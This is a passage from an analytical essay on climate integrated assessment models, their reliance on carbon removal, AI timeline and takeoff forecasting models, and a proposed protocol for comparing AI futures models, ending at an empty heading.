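Emmerling and colleagues then ran WITCH, a full integrated assessment model, with eight discount rates, seven carbon budgets and three sets of removal technologies. With a budget of 1,000 billion tons and every technology available, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% raised the 2020 carbon price from $21 to $55 a ton. It also cut net removal over the century from 46% of the budget to 16%, a difference of about 300 billion tons. At a 5% rate, the generation living in 2080–2110 paid about four times as large a share of its income for climate policy as the generation of 2020–2050, while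 at 2–3% the shares were about equal.

The effect is probably smaller in other models. Across all budgets, each percentage point on the discount rate added 11.7 points to the overshoot when WITCH included direct air capture, but 5.7 points when BECCS was the only removal technology. Five other models with similar budgets averaged an overshoot of only 14%.

One argument for a 5% discount rate is that it is close to market interest rates, which investors respond to. But Emmerling and colleagues argue that a plan spanning generations should use the 2–3% that surveyed experts recommend. They want modelers to discuss and harmonize the rate. If every team switched to 2%, the models would still share a single assumption, so it would be more informative for each team to run both 2% and 5%.

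The models also represented few of the obstacles that large-scale removal would face. The WITCH runs had no separate limits to protect food supplies or biodiversity, and they allowed the world's annual capacity for direct air capture to grow by up to a billion tons each year. Models of this kind also leave out the difficulty of finding a government willing to pay for removals in 2080 because people emitted too much in 2030.

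### How much the scenarios removed

Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, counted 116 scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, global emissions became net negative in the second half of the century. BECCS removed 2–10 billion tons a year by 2050 and, in some scenarios, 1,000 billion tons or more over the century. The remaining budget for a 66% chance of staying below 2°C was at most 1,200 billion tons, so removals on that scale nearly doubled what people could emit.

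Fuss and colleagues also cite a comparison of ten Earth system models, which calculated the emissions that would fit a given path of carbon dioxide concentrations. Two-thirds of them needed net negative emissions. Although these models contain no economics, their results are not independent support, because the path, which peaks and then declines, came from an integrated assessment model that already used BECCS.

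Scenarios in the sixth assessment relied on BECCS just as widely. *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports that 516 of the assessment's 540 scenarios that met the Paris Agreement's temperature goal included BECCS. The amount they used varied widely. The IPCC reported that BECCS removed 30–780 billion tons by 2100 in scenarios with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C.

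Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, estimate that people now remove about 2.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting and regrowing forests. BECCS removed 0.51 million tons in 2025, at three plants in the United States. One of them, in Illinois, had stopped injecting carbon dioxide for almost a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir. BECCS would have to grow by 39–48% a year to reach the 2–10 billion tons a year in the fifth assessment's scenarios by 2050. That is faster than solar power grew between 1998 and 2010.

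### The critics and the modelers

Fuss and colleagues, some of them modelers, named four uncertainties about BECCS without rejecting it: whether there was enough land and safe storage, how oceans and forests would respond to carbon removal, what it would cost, and whether the public and institutions would support it. Oceans and land currently absorb about half of the carbon people emit, but they would absorb less, and could release some, if people removed carbon from the air for decades.

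Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters went further in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). Magill (2016) quotes them calling the technologies "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If people emit 1,400 billion tons expecting to remove 400 billion, but remove only 100 billion, they will overshoot the budget by 300 billion tons and cannot reverse the earlier decision. Anderson said in the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction* that the promise of removal lets today's politicians leave carbon cuts to later generations.

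Defenders replied in *Science* that negative emissions are like a life preserver thrown to a drowning person, which may not work but is better than nothing. According to Geoengineering Monitor, Anderson and Peters answered that it was more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent because we might save them with a device nobody has developed yet. The dispute is partly about whether the prospect of removal makes governments cut emissions less now. The scenarios can't show whether it does, because with a fixed carbon budget to 2100, allowing more removal later will normally produce smaller cuts at first in a model, whatever real governments would do.

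Modelers had two better replies than the life preserver argument. Scenarios without removal technologies were all substantially more expensive, as Fuss and colleagues acknowledged. Some emissions from farming, industry and transport are also very hard to eliminate, so the world will probably need some removal to balance them. But neither reply explains why so many scenarios needed hundreds of billions of tons of *net* removal.

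In 2019 Rogelj, Huppmann and a group of fellow modelers largely conceded this point. They wrote in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* that the link between low warming and large carbon removals late in the century was not robust and came mostly from how modelers had designed the scenarios. In Carbon Brief's *How to avoid unfair and risky climate change scenarios*, they called relying on massive late removals "a very risky strategy".

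### Asking a different question

Rogelj and colleagues replaced the single budget for the century with three choices. The modeler sets the year when carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, the total emitted until then, and the net amount removed each year afterward. Temperature peaks at about the time of net zero, so the first two choices set the peak and the third sets how fast the world cools later. The discount rate can still affect the timing of cuts before net zero, but has little effect on the peak.

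Researchers tried net removals of 0, 3.7, 7.3 and 11 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year in one model, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM. The model could keep warming low even with zero net removal, though the temperature then stayed near its peak. Large net removal had seemed necessary for low warming, but it was now an option the modeler could choose.

In *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (2020), Johansson, Azar and colleagues also found in two models that the amount of net negative emissions depends largely on how modelers write the target. Peters, who co-wrote the 2016 criticism, took part in this test.

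In 2021 nine modeling teams published a full comparison of the two designs. Each team ran a range of budgets twice, once counting emissions until 2100 and once counting them only until net zero. In the second case, later removal could not make up for an overshoot. With a budget of 500 billion tons, counting to 2100 delayed net zero by 5 to 15 years and raised peak warming by 0.08–0.16°C.

In scenarios that limited warming to 1.5°C, avoiding the overshoot lowered near-term GDP by 0.5–4.8% compared with the matching overshoot scenarios. By 2100, GDP was about 1.2% higher on average without the overshoot for the 1.5 and 2°C targets, even before counting any benefit from avoided climate damage. In most of these scenarios, avoiding the overshoot was cheaper overall if the discount rate was below about 2%. The new design shows how the comparison depends on the discount rate, but it doesn't settle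 which rate to use.

Some removal was still needed under the new rules. When emissions reached net zero under a budget of 1,000 billion tons, the models were removing from about 5 billion to more than 10 billion tons a year to balance the remaining emissions. This is much better evidence that removal is useful than the 101 scenarios were, because it doesn't depend on letting models overshoot and remove the excess later. The mix of forests and BECCS varied a lot between models, so the nine teams reached no common answer about which method to use.

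Even this result depends on assumptions the teams shared. When Rogelj and colleagues banned carbon capture and storage entirely, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM had no solution, meaning that no path satisfied all the constraints, one of which was that population, income and energy use followed a middle-of-the-road pathway. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues had already used the same model in 2018 with very different assumptions about energy use. In their scenario, more efficient buildings, vehicles and appliances cut the world's energy demand in 2050 to about 40% below its level at the time of the study, although incomes rose. The scenario limited warming to 1.5°C without BECCS or any other carbon capture, though it still required regrowing forests.

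The model had therefore shown carbon capture to be indispensable if energy demand developed as usual, but not in general. A cost-minimizing model can't predict whether people would accept the changes in Grubler's scenario.

An organizer who suspects that a result comes from the scenario's design can copy this method. Every team runs the original scenario and a second version that changes only the suspect feature, such as the budget's end date. If the result disappears from all the models in the second version, that feature was responsible. The organizer can also ban the option the models rely on and ask each team to find another solution. Teams that find none should report which constraint stopped them, so that someone can test it.

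### Options that were missing from the databases

Adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't have exposed these assumptions. If no team includes a technology, the ensemble contains no disagreement about it, and a reader may take its absence as a finding. Gidden and colleagues counted how many scenarios covered each removal method, first in the sixth assessment and then in a new comparison of eight global models:

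| Method | Sixth assessment (540 scenarios) | New comparison (24 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Forests | 98% | 100% |
| BECCS | 96% | 100% |
| Direct air capture | 27% | 96% |
| Enhanced weathering (spreading crushed rock) | 1% | 83% |
| Biochar | under 1% | 50% |
| Ocean methods | 0% | 25% |

The increase is somewhat exaggerated because the older figures count methods that appear in the published results, while the newer ones count methods that a model can represent. The most striking omission is biochar, charcoal made from plant material that people mix into soil to keep the carbon there for a long time. Only one of the 540 scenarios included it. In 2025, biochar accounted for 1.46 million of the 2.04 million tons that all the newer methods removed, almost three times as much as BECCS. However, about two-thirds of the biochar figure was carbon that trees had absorbed in earlier years.

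For the new comparison, Gidden and colleagues asked the teams to protect food supplies and ecosystems, and checked the results against published limits on how fast new technologies can grow. They mostly let each team decide how strict to make its sustainability limits, which may explain some of the differences between the models. In the scenarios with the fastest possible action, removals in 2050 ranged from 6.5 to 13.3 billion tons a year. Most of the total effort up to net zero still came from cutting emissions, with removals contributing 9–20%.

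Real projects are already far behind these scenarios. The *Executive summary* of the same assessment (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer methods remove about 70 million tons a year by 2030 in the scenarios with the fastest action. To get there from 2 million tons in 2025, removals would have to double every year, but they grew by 36% a year over the previous five years. Projects in operation or under construction would bring capacity to only 8.4 million tons, and in recent years companies have built 20% of what they planned.

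In the new comparison, Gidden and colleagues count a scenario as consistent with the Paris Agreement if warming peaks at no more than 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. After decades of high emissions, every such path now overshoots 1.5°C, as does even the lowest of the new CMIP7 scenarios, so meeting this definition requires net removal. With the fastest action, median removals rise from 10.9 billion tons a year at net zero to 15.3 billion in 2100. If the world waits ten years, they reach 23.6 billion. A further scenario in which the temperature stays at its peak would show how much of that removal is needed to stop the warming and how much to reverse it.

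## What AI futures models assume and where they differ

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and takeoff is how fast it improves after that. A few small groups have built quantitative models of both. Economists use simpler calculations to estimate AI's effect on productivity. The results range from a productivity gain of less than 1% in ten years to AI outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything before 2028. Each group chose its own question, inputs and definitions, so the gap between the results greatly overstates some disagreements and hides others.

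### From the brain to a feedback loop

The older models start from the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, and forecast when developers would reach that amount. The median forecast was 2050. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra computation, in a measure called effective compute. If new software needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles.

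Tom Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, set the target in the same way but added a feedback loop. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow between automating 20% of them and all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, software improves and effective compute grows faster.

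Both models use a semi-endogenous growth equation, which economists developed to describe ideas getting harder to find. In its usual form it is

growth rate of A = k R^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and k is a constant. As A rises, the same effort yields less growth. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only singularity, or a software intelligence explosion.

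With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected. Newer data, with the same equations, move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### The AI Futures Model

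The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's December 2025 model uses a benchmark instead of the comparison with the brain. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of coding task they can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. The model extrapolates the trend in time horizons until AI can replace a leading company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder.

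The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs coding ability and research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The two milestones after that are Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. Each forecaster enters a range for every parameter, and the computer runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. AI Futures Project says data support only some of the values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

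The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, prefers a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last, which gives an Automated Coder in 2029. A plain exponential, with everything else unchanged, gives 2034. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as it had been doing recently, the plain exponential gives 2030.

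Takeoff depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the group's earlier model, ten doublings take 3.2 years. With a ratio of 1.2, the new model's median when only research taste improves, they take 26 years, though doublings get shorter in 38% of that model's simulations. The full model also adds computers over time, so its takeoffs are faster than in this example.

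### Adding up tasks

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity. It assumes that about 20% of US work is exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. If the cost of that work falls by 14.4% on average, total productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, over the decade.

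Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same framework in 2024, using their own reading of the evidence, and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much. Both estimates use the same equation, so the difference is a team effect like the one in the wheat studies. Both also take AI's ability as an input, so neither can show a feedback from AI to AI research.

| | Davidson's takeoff model | GATE | AI Futures Model | Acemoglu |
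|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AGI | AGI | Automated Coder, then Superhuman AI Researcher and beyond | Productivity after ten years |
| Data | Brain-based compute requirement, trends in compute and algorithms | Brain-based compute requirement, trends in compute and algorithms | METR's time horizons; later also coding speedups and revenue | Exposure of tasks to AI, measured cost savings |
| AI speeding up AI research | Task by task | Task by task | First coding, then research taste | Not included |
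| Bottlenecks | Computers for experiments, harder ideas | Computers for experiments, harder ideas | The same, plus slower growth in compute and staff | Tasks that are hard or unprofitable to automate |
| Latest result | Late 2020s or early 2030s | 2034 | Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, if METR's November estimate is right | 0.66% in total |

The dates in the last row are for different events, so the gap between two dates doesn't measure how much the models disagree. An AI could replace every AI researcher in 2027 and still be unable to do most other jobs until 2034, in which case the AI Futures Model and GATE would both be right. Acemoglu's figure is compatible with an early Automated Coder, since programmers at AI companies are a tiny part of the economy, but it conflicts with AI that can do all office work before 2028.

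Some forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has estimated what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so its dates are projections under that assumption. Before then, some of the group's forecasters had assumed no slowdown, although the supplementary material implied that they had allowed for one.

A model's result can also differ from its authors' opinions. Ege Erdil, who presented GATE for Epoch AI on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?*, has long held later timelines than GATE's 2034. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett give timelines for major milestones that differ by factors of two or three. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year at 2055–2060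 and Barnett's at 2035–2040.

### How far one team's results moved

When the AI Futures Project revises a forecast, it publishes its reasons, so readers can see whether a date moved because of a change in the model, the evidence or someone's judgment.

| Update | Movement | Model | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3–5 years later | Diminishing returns, limited computers for experiments, a corrected bug | Time horizons grew more slowly than expected | Slower future growth in compute and staff |
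| April 2026 | Automated Coder about 1.5 years earlier | No major change | METR's revised series, three new AI models | Faster doubling, lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new ways to date the Automated Coder, time for retraining | Staff surveys, company revenue | Weights on the three methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Several simple extrapolations, filtered simulations | METR's study of Anthropic | How much to trust each method |

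Most of the December 2025 delay came from correcting the model. AI Futures Project breaks down a five-year shift in the result with median settings. About two years came from a smaller effect of partly automated research, one from including the computers that experiments need, one from lower growth in compute and staff, and one from other parameters. The only new observation, slower growth of time horizons, accounts for 0.6 years, or 12%. One error was assuming that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, no matter how hard new ideas became to find.

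Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had partly allowed for such mistakes. When the old model gave December 2028, Lifland's own median for a similar milestone was 2030. The new model gave late 2030 with Lifland's settings, and Lifland adjusted that to mid-2032, again mainly to account for unknown errors and for data shortages that the model leaves out.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements explain much of the change. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months. If the time horizon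 grows exponentially at that constant rate, the lower requirement would account for about a third of the 18-month shift in his median.

By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew what length was enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

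The starting value for uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date "independently". Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the same person guessed the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing values. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time than the survey data implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster.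 Deferring to them may well have made the doubling time more accurate, but it also made the forecasts less independent.

### The METR report and the jump to 2027

The largest revision followed METR's 11-week study of one company, Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Three months earlier, such a speedup by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's simulations.

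The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the kept simulations. Simple extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and reported uplift gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

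Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound but its parameters were inaccurate. But an observation that had less than a 4% chance of occurring under the model is also a sign that the equations may be wrong, and filtering can't correct them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

Anthropic's estimate also depends on analysts' choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and is 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Attributing the same 80% of the speedup to AI would reduce 1.4 to about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising under the AI Futures Model. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),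 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Companies have strong reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive, and in a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute by itself speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

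Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that employees report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at as much as 12x. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7x speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median answer equated going back to an older model with losing 40% of headcount, which implies a speedup of about 1.3x. OpenAI is a different company, so this doesn't refute the Anthropic figures, but asking people what they would give up seems better than asking them to estimate a multiple.

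Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could also be a one-time step that OpenAI took earlier, with no feedback loop involved. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed once, when it began training models to reason in 2024. Results from the next few models should help distinguish the two explanations, since progress after a one-time step would follow a steeper straight line, while a feedback loop should keep making the line steeper.

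### Why one forecaster expects 2027 and another 2040

Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts on November 27, 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably speed up a lot, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly.

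Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He disagrees mainly about the software-only singularity. He doubts that better AI could keep producing progress through many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of computers and real-world data, and puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%. In the earlier Epoch AI discussion, he also argued that common sense, acting on one's own and physical work are harder to automate than mathematics or coding, partly because evolution took so long to produce them.

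Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their medians suggest, because a disagreement about one probability can move a median by more than a decade. Patel puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. Suppose both agreed that without an explosion, full automation was equally likely in any year from 2029 to 2059. Someone who gave an explosion a 20% chance would then reach even odds of full automation in 2040, after 37.5% of those 30 years, while someone who gave it 55% would reach them before 2029.

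*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits that probability into three conditions. More capable AI has to supply much more research labor, that labor has to produce more research without running short of computers, and the research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the METR report strongly supports the first condition. He also thinks it rules out the strictest version of the objection that a shortage of computers would block the second, since progress doubled without a matching rise in the growth of compute. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and he thinks the outcome could go either way. Even without continuing acceleration, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

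Tadepalli adds that evidence about AI research doesn't show how hard it would be to extend that ability to every other field, where data may be harder to collect. The AI Futures Model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its results give little reason to think this would be easy.

Erdil's forecast has also moved. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. If he still means roughly the same thing by full automation, his median has moved about 15 years earlier, a larger shift than Kokotajlo's.

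### Shared data, equations and authors

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model on them, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the same series to judge that progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than before. If the series measures the wrong thing, both will be wrong for the same reason.

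There are signs that METR's time horizon generalizes badly to other tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 33 equals 20 months of growth, so a forecaster's choice of tasks can matter as much as a year of new evidence.

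The models also share compute trends and origins. Davidson's model and GATE took their compute requirement from Cotra's approach. The AI Futures Model dropped the comparison with the brain but kept effective compute and the assumption that ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project also used a toy model by Davidson for its November forecast.

The authors know one another well. Cotra, who works at METR, extrapolated the same METR report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland. A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced much shorter timelines in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), citing the report and with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Even Redwood Research's skeptical *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and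 Lifland. Comments from rivals catch mistakes, and nothing here suggests that anyone copied a number without thinking. But the forecasts that moved to earlier dates in November 2026 did so largely because of one report on one company, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent forecasts, though we can't calculate how many until more of them have come due.

Forecasts of AI progress have so far erred in both directions, unlike those for solar power, which shared an error in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated progress over 18 months, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the real pace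 at about 65% of the scenario's, and later data raised that estimate to about 75%.

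## Designing an intercomparison of AI futures models

Nobody seems to have published an intercomparison of AI futures models, but researchers have tried parts of the idea, and at least one group has called for something close to it. The obvious name, AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), already refers to a project that compares AI systems that simulate weather and climate (Henn, 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*).

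### What researchers have tried so far

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest exercise, though it surveyed people instead of running models. It gave economists, AI experts, proven forecasters and members of the public the same three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was and made economic forecasts, giving quantiles for the main questions.

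The researchers could then divide the variance in the forecasts by source. For US economic growth to 2030, economists' disagreement about what AI would do to the economy within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance. Their disagreement about how likely rapid progress was accounted for 0.3%, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counted disagreement about which of those two was likelier as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little, since the median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A more serious problem is that each scenario bundled software skills with robotics, so two economists could picture different things under the same label. Researchers also can't rerun an economist with a different input, as they could a model.

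AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.1% to 30%. The article had to apply forecasts for the world economy, and for productivity in 47 countries, to US GDP. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% is a total over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios of up to 18% are for growth in one year, so the yearly gap is about 250-fold, not 25-fold as the article states. A protocol that specified the units would have prevented this error.

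Other economists have written scenarios for their own models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers modest, substantial and extreme change to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world of specialized AI tools with a world of self-replicating AI agents, up to 2045. The two studies use different scenarios and different models, so a reader can't tell which causes a difference in their results.

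*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND publication, comes closest to asking for an intercomparison. It calls for outsiders to test influential AI timeline models as hard as modelers test climate and macroeconomic ones, by challenging the main assumptions, varying the inputs and checking predictions against outcomes. The paper discloses that language models drafted most of its text under human direction and review. Energy researchers are also rethinking their own comparisons. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open platform that AI modelers could borrow from.

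### A proposed protocol

What follows is a proposal that nobody has tried, and the teams would probably want to change some of its numbers.

**Milestones.** Every team would report dates for the same four events. Three come from the AI Futures Model: the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The fourth is the first year in which US GDP grows by more than 5%. The Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That preference is hard to observe, so the organizers would appoint a panel in advance to judge when AI has reached each milestone. A team whose model has no counterpart for a milestone would leave it blank. For example, GATE's date for AGI doesn't belong in the Automated Coder column.

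Every team would work from one shared file, which would set the cutoff date for data, the growth rates for training compute, experimental compute and research staff, and the estimate of how much AI already speeds up research. The file would also include the assumption that no government deliberately slows development.

The research speed-up needs a careful definition, because one team could enter 2 and another 10 for the same company. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had doubled in speed, and Cotra works out what that requires. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Software progress depends on researchers and on computers for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling it takes nine times as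 much research labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra ends up with a labor speed-up of about 10. The file would define the speed-up as the factor by which AI raises the growth rate of software efficiency, given the same staff and computers.

**Scenarios.** The four scenarios would combine two assumptions about compute with two about how much AI speeds up software progress. Compute would either keep growing at its recent rate or grow half as fast. The factor by which AI multiplies the pace of software progress would either stay at its current value or double every year. That value could be about 2. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which implies a software factor of 2.4 if software used to supply half of overall progress, or 2.05 if it supplied two-thirds. In the two scenarios where the factor doubles, it would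 reach 4 after one year and 8 after two.

Prescribing the speed-up overrides the feedback loop, the part of these models that forecasters disagree about most. Teams whose models can calculate the speed-up would therefore also run both compute assumptions with the loop switched on, much as CMIP7 has some climate models run one scenario with and without prescribed carbon dioxide. If the results are similar when the speed-up is prescribed but differ widely when the models calculate it, the loop is the main source of the disagreement.

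Economic models could be added at a later step. Korinek and colleagues' model calculates GDP, wages and unemployment from a path of AI capabilities, so it could use the timeline models' output as its input.

**Outputs.** Teams would submit seven quantiles for each date, from 5% to 95%, and write "after 2100" for any quantile later than that. They would also submit the individual simulations, because the length of a takeoff can't be calculated from the median dates. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, 2030 and 2040 in three simulations, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2034, 2031 and 2041. The median dates are 2030 and 2034, four years apart, but the gaps within the simulations are six years, one year and one year, so the median gap is one year.

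Each team would also run its model once with its own inputs and give the probability of reaching each milestone by certain years. A program should check these probabilities for consistency as teams submit them. Karger and colleagues had to drop 11–21% of economists' forecasts from their analysis, depending on the question, because the overall forecast and the forecast for the rapid scenario implied an impossible (negative) variance for the slower scenarios.

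Teams would send their first results to someone outside the comparison, who would publish them all on the same day. Two weeks later, teams could revise their results, stating whether they had found an error, changed an assumption or done neither. The data cutoff would still apply. Otherwise, a report that appeared between the two submissions might lead all the teams to change their results at once, and nobody could tell whether they had learned from the report or from one another. Two weeks is long enough for this to happen. Cotra published an extrapolation of METR's November report one day after it appeared, and the AI Futures Project published new forecasts four days after that. Teams would report the effect of any news that arrived between submissions in a separate file.

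### Several teams setting up one model

To measure the team effect, the organizers would ask several teams to choose the parameters of one public model without consulting one another. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone enter parameters for Davidson's takeoff model and includes a summary of 10,000 simulations. *GATE* (2025) also has a public sandbox, and the AI Futures Model has a website where visitors can change the model's settings.

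Suppose eight teams run the same model and their median dates have a standard deviation of 3 years, while the dates from different models, each run by its own team, have a standard deviation of 3.5 years. If teams differ as much when running the other models as they do with this one, their choices account for about 73% of the variance in published dates (9/12.25). Arguing about parameters would then do more to explain the disagreement than building another model. The 73% would still be a rough figure, because eight teams provide only seven independent differences, one more than the French wheat studies had.

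The AI Futures Project already publishes separate results for each of its forecasters, but the forecasters discuss their settings and sometimes defer to one another. A proper test needs people from outside the group, such as economists and chip analysts, with a day of training on the model. Some of them will misunderstand a parameter, so the organizers should ask each team to explain in a sentence or two what it thinks each important parameter means. The explanations would help the organizers separate misunderstandings from real differences of opinion.

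### Two models exchanging inputs

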